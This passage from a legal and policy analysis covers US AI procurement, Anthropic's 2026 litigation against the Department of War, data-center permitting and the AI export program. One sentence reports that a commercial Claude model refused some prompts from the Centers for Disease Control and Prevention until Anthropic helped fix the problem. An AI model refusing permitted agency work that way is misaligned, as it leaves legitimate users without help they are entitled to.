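The answer changes if the agency refuses to buy the government model unless the company also rewrites Woke GPT. That condition controls speech outside the contract, as the prostitution policy did in the 2013 case.

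The First Amendment analysis also changes if the government model passes every test but the agency cancels the contract because the company's chief executive criticized Trump. The relevant case is *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996). Keen Umbehr hauled trash for a Kansas county and publicly criticized its commissioners, who then ended his contract. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from retaliation, as it does public employees. Judges weigh the contractor's interest in speaking against the government's interest in running its operations well, using a test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). The Court left open whether companies bidding for new contracts have the same protection, which matters here because the order mainly governs new contracts.

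In another variation, the government does not restrict the company's other products or opinions. An agency offers veterans the model to help them write appeals, but blocks it from drafting any argument that the agency's rules are discriminatory. The veterans could invoke *Velazquez*, because the government would be paying for their speech and then removing the arguments it disliked.

### Anthropic v. Department of War

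In March 2026 Anthropic sued the government for retaliation, though not over the "woke AI" order. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had been using Anthropic's Claude models under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Hegseth set a February 27 deadline, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused the day before.

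On the day of the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth accused it of "corporate virtue-signaling", ordered his department to designate it a supply chain risk, and said no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designations followed in early March under two statutes. Challenges under each statute go to a different court, so Anthropic filed two cases.

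Judge Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, blocked all three measures with a preliminary injunction on March 26. *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* quotes her view that the department has a "prerogative to decide what AI product it uses". She had to decide whether the government broke the law by going further. Trump's ban, for instance, would have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website.

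Parloff (2026) live-blogged the July 30 hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* for Lawfare. Judge Lin asked the government's lawyer, James Harlow, to imagine that officials canceled the defense contracts of everyone who had ever criticized the president, on the ground that they could not be trusted. Harlow said that the *Pickering* test would still apply and that the outcome would depend on the facts. He argued that trust matters more with AI than with a rifle because a buyer can take a rifle apart, while an AI developer can build its moral judgments into each new version of a model without telling anyone. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, replied that this is true of every AI developer. He added that a saboteur would have agreed to any terms the government wanted rather than publicly oppose them.

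On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied a three-part test for retaliation: whether the company engaged in protected speech, whether the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and whether the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government said it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin didn't believe this. The two restrictions had been in place for two years, while the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance and praised its work. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, a senior official emailed Amodei about a contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

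She also held that the *Pickering* test did not apply, because the government had used its sovereign power, not just its power as a customer. She added that Anthropic would win under that test too.

But in the other case, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the second designation on September 25 by 2 votes to 1. The majority accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company because of its "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not because of that advocacy (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

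The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under her statute, which defines a supply chain risk more narrowly. But the two courts drew different conclusions about motive from much of the same evidence. Lin's reading seems more convincing for the measures announced on February 27, since many of the reasons Trump and Hegseth gave publicly were about the company's politics. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a later, formal decision with a narrower effect, for which the contract dispute is a more plausible explanation.

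On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had overlooked Hegseth's own words, including "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "ideology", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse's Lawfare article *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November.

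Two people who defended the administration's AI policies in Lawfare supported Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Department of War. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that Rozenshtein filed a supporting brief on March 13, 2026, and that Dean Ball joined another. Rozenshtein has since joined Anthropic, which is a reason for some caution about his later views on the company's disputes. His support for Anthropic is consistent with his defense of the order, though, because he said in 2025 that contractors keep their own First Amendment rights.

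### What the rulings mean for the order

Neither court ruled on the order, but both accepted the premise Rozenshtein's argument most depends on. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and the D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon insist on a contract term. A vendor that lost a sale for refusing to accept the Unbiased AI Principles would have a weak claim under either ruling.

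A vendor that accepted the principles and then lost its contract after a public quarrel with the White House would have a stronger case. Officials could say that its model failed the neutrality requirement, which is vague enough that a court might find it hard to prove them wrong. Judges would then look at the timing, how the agency treated other vendors with similar models, and what officials said. Trump used "woke" to describe Anthropic itself, not any answer that Claude gave, and evidence of that kind could turn a dispute over a product into a retaliation case.

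The litigation also bears on whether vendors can keep government and public models separate. Lin's order describes Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial model instead, and it refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem. So at least one developer already runs separate products, as Rozenshtein expected. But Harlow's argument about moral judgments built into new versions, which the D.C. Circuit partly accepted, assumes that a company's values enter a model during training. An official who took that view of political bias would not be satisfied with a new system prompt.

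Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, points out that Lin left open the broader question of whether a company's choices about how people may use its technology are themselves protected speech. *Expressive Governance Is a First Amendment Threat Hiding in Plain Sight*, published in Tech Policy Press by another person who filed a brief in the case, suggests a way to decide such disputes without settling that question. Courts would require the executive to identify a law that clearly authorizes it to use a discretionary power in a way that burdens speech. A challenger to the "woke AI" order could then ask which statute lets a president write political standards into purchasing rules. The government speech doctrine doesn't resolve that, because it concerns what the government may say, not which branch gets to decide.

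## Whether the government could carry out the plan, speed up data centers and export American AI

The AI Action Plan pleased people who agree on little else. In his July 28 article, Frazier attributed this partly to its contents. People afraid of AI-designed weapons got government testing of models, people focused on China got support for open models and military adoption, and people worried about jobs got retraining programs. He thought the White House had kept these groups' support by delaying decisions about which of the 90 recommendations mattered most. The plan's outcome would then depend on how officials set priorities, whether agencies had enough staff, and whether the public began to pay attention.

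He expected the infrastructure plans to do better than contested ideas such as the limit on state funding, because the Energy Department already had projects under way and members of Congress like construction jobs.

### Staff, money and deadlines

Frazier's main example of an overloaded agency was NIST, the federal standards agency. The White House wanted it to revise its AI risk framework, evaluate China's most advanced models and write standards for high-security data centers. He thought this work would strain even a fully staffed NIST, and the agency had recently lost many employees. Its parent, the Commerce Department, had to take on AI testing and technology diplomacy while still running export controls, and the House's budget proposal would have cut its funding by 2.5 percent.

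The budget cut is the weaker part of his case because it was small and only proposed. The staffing problem was more serious. Fist told the July 24 panel of Frazier and colleagues that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the NIST office that tests models, had about 20 people and "a shoestring budget". Chilson pointed out that Biden's 2023 order had given agencies far more to do.

Dean Ball answered the same worry in his August interview with Frazier and colleagues. He said the drafters had used their months of negotiation with agencies to settle the scope of each recommendation, and had changed some to fit an agency's staff and funding. They did not ask for money to be moved between budgets. He still conceded that "there's totally execution risk". Frazier had asked about an agency with a dozen or two dozen new tasks, but by Ball's account the drafters were checking one task at a time,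 and an agency that could manage any one of these tasks may not be able to manage it alongside 20 others.

Ball also said he wished the plan had been more specific about the electrical grid. The drafters kept that part general because the underlying proposals weren't ready. The gap was significant because electricity is one of the main limits on building data centers.

Fist said of the plan's recommendations that it was "very unlikely that the specific things will happen" unless an executive order gave an agency a mandatory task with a deadline. The panelists had not analyzed the signed orders, which set deadlines for only some tasks. The permitting order gives agencies ten days to list existing categorical exclusions and 180 days for a water permit review and for guidance on polluted sites. It has no deadline for creating new exclusions, offering financial support or opening federal land.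 The export order gives the Commerce Department 90 days to set up its program but sets no date for inviting proposals.

### How the permitting order works

Fist began his case for faster permits with electricity. He cited Anthropic's estimate that training one of its most advanced models would take five gigawatts by about 2028, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Developers had bought up much of the spare capacity in the United States and were starting to look abroad, for example to the United Arab Emirates. Egan thought going abroad was risky for the most powerful systems, especially in countries with ties to China. She also cited 400 gigawatts as the capacity China had added in a single year.

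The permitting order, the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), covers data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of demand for AI work. That is about a tenth of a large reactor's output. The order also covers supporting infrastructure for those data centers, such as power lines, gas turbines and chip factories. A supporting project qualifies if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand itself, or if it protects national security. The secretaries of defense, the interior, commerce and energy can each designate other projects.

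Most of the order concerns the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal actions, such as leasing land or granting a permit. NEPA normally doesn't apply to a private data center that is built on private land and needs no federal approval or money. The order can therefore do little for a developer whose main obstacle is a county zoning board or a local utility.

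Agencies can create a categorical exclusion only for activities that normally have no significant environmental effect. Once one agency has an exclusion, others can adopt it. Fist said an exclusion could not cover a nuclear reactor, for example, but might cover soil sampling and other site studies, preliminary design, and the installation of transformers and switchgear. The developer could then finish those steps while the agency reviewed the reactor, and so save months.

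Exclusions for early steps like soil sampling are fairly easy to defend in court. An exclusion for an entire data center would be much harder to defend, because its cooling water, backup generators and power supply may have significant effects. Courts also don't let agencies divide one project into small pieces to avoid studying the whole.

The order's funding rule could remove some projects from NEPA review altogether. Suppose a company builds a $1 billion data center on private land with a $400 million federal loan. Because the loan covers less than 50 percent of the cost, the agency presumes that it lacks substantial control over the project and need not review the loan. If the company also needs a federal permit to fill a wetland, that permit is a separate federal action. In 2023, Congress exempted loans and similar aid when an agency has too little control over how the recipient uses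 the money, but it did not set a percentage. Trump's order added the 50 percent figure, so a judge could still find that a loan below that share gives the agency substantial control if it carries detailed conditions.

Trump also told the Interior and Energy departments to offer sites on federal land, and the Defense Department to competitively lease suitable land on military bases. He told the Environmental Protection Agency to find polluted former industrial sites that developers could reuse. Biden's revoked order had also offered federal land, but tied it to clean power.

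### Environmental objections and the limits of executive action

In the plan, the White House recommended exploring whether data centers needed a nationwide Clean Water Act permit, and in the order Trump told the Army to review the question. Neither document created the permit that Inside Climate News described. Trump also directed the Environmental Protection Agency to change rules under the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and the law on toxic chemicals to speed up projects. Officials are to assess the effects of ten years of common construction work on endangered species in a single review. This saves time but can miss a problem at a particular site. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) lists environmental justice, the concern that pollution falls hardest on poor and minority communities, among the order's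 topics.

Fist's answer to environmentalists was that groups that sue over permits often undermine their own goals, because many of the large projects waiting to connect to the grid are clean energy. That is a good argument for permitting reform in general, and the order does cover transmission lines, which wind and solar farms need. But the order names gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal as power sources, not wind or solar, so it offers clean projects less than his argument would suggest.

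He called the plan's permitting proposals "pretty modest", said their combined effect might be moderate, and said that action by Congress would help most. Egan asked how much the executive branch could achieve alone when some of the longest delays come from lawsuits, particularly over transmission lines that cross several jurisdictions. Fist replied that he was "not optimistic overall", but he hoped that Republicans in Congress had been waiting for the administration to choose its priorities and would now write bills.

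Egan's objection is strong, because an executive order cannot take away anyone's right to sue under a statute. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies about how much environmental study is enough. That makes NEPA suits harder to win, but people can still file them or sue under other laws.

In December 2025 the House passed the SPEED Act, which would narrow NEPA reviews and shorten the time for filing a lawsuit from six years to 150 days. Such a bill generally needs some Democratic votes in the Senate.

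The Energy Department moved faster to select land. On July 24, 2025, the day after Trump signed the order, it chose four of its sites for data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It had begun looking for sites months earlier, so the choice supports Frazier's point that infrastructure had a head start but is poor evidence that the order sped anything up.

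### The November 2026 votes

Frazier thought the plan's survival might depend on public indifference. Voters ranked AI well below health care and the economy among their concerns, and he warned that visible harm could change this, as the Three Mile Island accident had changed opinion about nuclear power. Ball told Frazier and colleagues that one test would be whether data centers raised electricity prices or made the supply less reliable. He thought this problem could be solved but was unsure whether anyone would do it.

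On November 3, 2026, local voters in 10 states decided 41 measures on data centers and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

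These results show that people in dozens of communities were no longer indifferent, but they don't measure national opinion, because places already fighting over a project are more likely to hold a vote. Ball came closer than Frazier to naming what ended the indifference. Frazier had listed high-profile failures, lost jobs and privacy breaches as possible triggers, and had expected infrastructure to be among the plan's more popular parts. The permitting order gives federal officials no power to overrule a town's zoning decision, so the votes can block projects that faster federal reviews were meant to help.

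### From the diffusion rule to full-stack exports

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which required licenses for exports of advanced chips worldwide. The rule largely exempted a small group of close allies, limited how many chips most other countries could buy, and continued to block exports to China. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it.

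The Action Plan instead recommended a program to promote exports. *Promoting the Stack*, an explainer from the AI policy think tank IAPS, quotes the recommendation. The Commerce Department would gather proposals from groups of companies, and several agencies would then help arrange deals that met American security requirements. The July 24 panel was judging this recommendation, which is much less detailed than the export order.

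The order requires each consortium to offer a full-stack export package, from chips to applications. The companies must also name the countries they want to sell to, explain who will build, own and run the data centers, and list the federal help they want. They must still obey export controls.

The Commerce Department selects packages after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the White House science office. Federal agencies can then support the winners with loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, feasibility studies and political risk insurance, which covers losses from events such as a foreign government seizing a project. The secretary of state chairs the group that coordinates this help.

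Egan called the change "super strategic". She argued that American labs have good commercial reasons to concentrate on the most advanced models, while many foreign governments want working tools for health care and economic growth. China can serve those governments without the best models if it offers a complete package with support. She therefore thought Washington had to encourage exports that the labs would neglect. Her argument is strongest for poorer countries, where profits are small, and weaker where American cloud companies already compete.

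Chilson also welcomed the change. He called Biden's policy "kind of an anti-diffusion rule" that had surprised friendly countries by including them. But he thought the new recommendation resembled "managed trade" and left a lot of room for micromanagement. The order supports his concern, since officials choose which companies get help and review their target markets and business models in advance.

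Brandt doubted that the government could do the diplomatic work. The State Department had kept some of its capacity, she said, but she understood that the secretary's science and technology adviser and some of the supporting staff were gone. She added that the White House wanted to work with like-minded partners when it was unclear how like-minded they were. She thought the plan's language about American values and its cultural references would not persuade allies that they were on the same team.

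### Chavez on sovereign AI

Brandt raised the question of trust briefly. Seven months later, Pablo Chavez, a former policy executive at Google and Microsoft, made it the center of a longer argument in the Lawfare article *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2026). The article examined the administration's promise to help other countries build "sovereign AI" with American technology. The term has no agreed definition, but governments generally use it to mean domestic control over AI models, data and computing.

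Chavez argued that the administration was offering less than sovereign AI. A partner country could decide how to configure an American system and which rules governed its use, while the advanced chips, leading models and much of the cloud infrastructure stayed under American control. He accepted that this might be enough for some governments. Many others want sovereign AI because they fear that Washington will change its rules, cut off access or use their dependence against them. The offer does not address that fear, because Washington could still do all three.

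He pointed out that the White House science office had not guaranteed continued access to the best American technology or the right to keep a system running after a break with the supplier. It also had not said whether a country could add Chinese models to an American package. Foreign customers also face a risk under the US CLOUD Act, which lets courts order a company subject to US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. Customers can reduce this risk by holding their own encryption keys, but they cannot eliminate it.

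Chavez counted about 40 government-backed sovereign AI projects in roughly 30 countries in 2024, and nearly 130 in more than 50 countries by January 2026. These counts don't show how much distrust of the United States contributed to the growth, and Chavez himself says governments also want to develop their economies and preserve their languages. His main example, India, is building national models and allocating computing power through a government program but still relies heavily on American chips, which shows that a country can hedge against the United States while continuing to buy its technology.

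As remedies, he proposed clearer terms on when Washington could suspend a service and rights to move to another supplier. He also wanted the export program to concentrate on countries that American companies might otherwise neglect. He warned that in a market like India, the program would add little to deals that companies would make anyway and might slow them down.

### The export program's record

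Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the program's rollout as delayed and sometimes confused. The Commerce Department began accepting proposals on April 1, 2026, more than eight months after Trump signed the order, and stopped accepting them on June 30. It received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026).

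According to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), the number of applications was three times the department's internal estimate. It also reports that officials worry the Commerce and State departments have too few people for their growing commercial diplomacy work. Frazier and Brandt had named those two departments a year earlier. The applications show that American companies want federal help, but they are little evidence of whether foreign governments want the packages.

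On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia in its AI export program. By then it had renamed the program American SI Exports, because Trump had ordered agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, explains that American diplomats will offer the consortia's packages to foreign buyers from a "menu". Chosen packages get faster export control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Selection does not guarantee a sale, so the list shows only what the companies are offering.

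In June, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urged the administration in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* to use the program as economic statecraft and not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. That concern applies to Salesforce, a business software company that leads one of the 33 consortia and says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Federal backing might still help it reach new countries, but counting packages can't show whether it does. A second phase, which opened for applications on November 30, lets companies seek help with a single deal without offering the full stack. This makes the program more flexible, but moves it further from Egan's idea of complete packages and closer to the case-by-case management that Chilson described.

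Egan had also predicted that the administration would keep strict controls on chips while promoting other exports, but the record is mixed. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the export of 879,868 fairly advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to a House committee report described in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026). The companies had asked for more than 3.4 million, and the approved sales may not all have taken place. In November the department also agreed to allow tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to go to Qatar, according to *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026).

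In the same week as the 33 consortia, the Commerce Department formally rescinded Biden's diffusion rule and introduced its own controls in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a license to supply chips to overseas data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will divert them.

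The rule took effect on publication, the kind of sudden change that Chavez said foreign governments feared. Companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips in those five countries without a license if they meet reporting requirements. A Malaysian company that wants to run its own data center has no such exemption, so the rule favors American operators at the expense of the domestic control that sovereign AI is supposed to provide.
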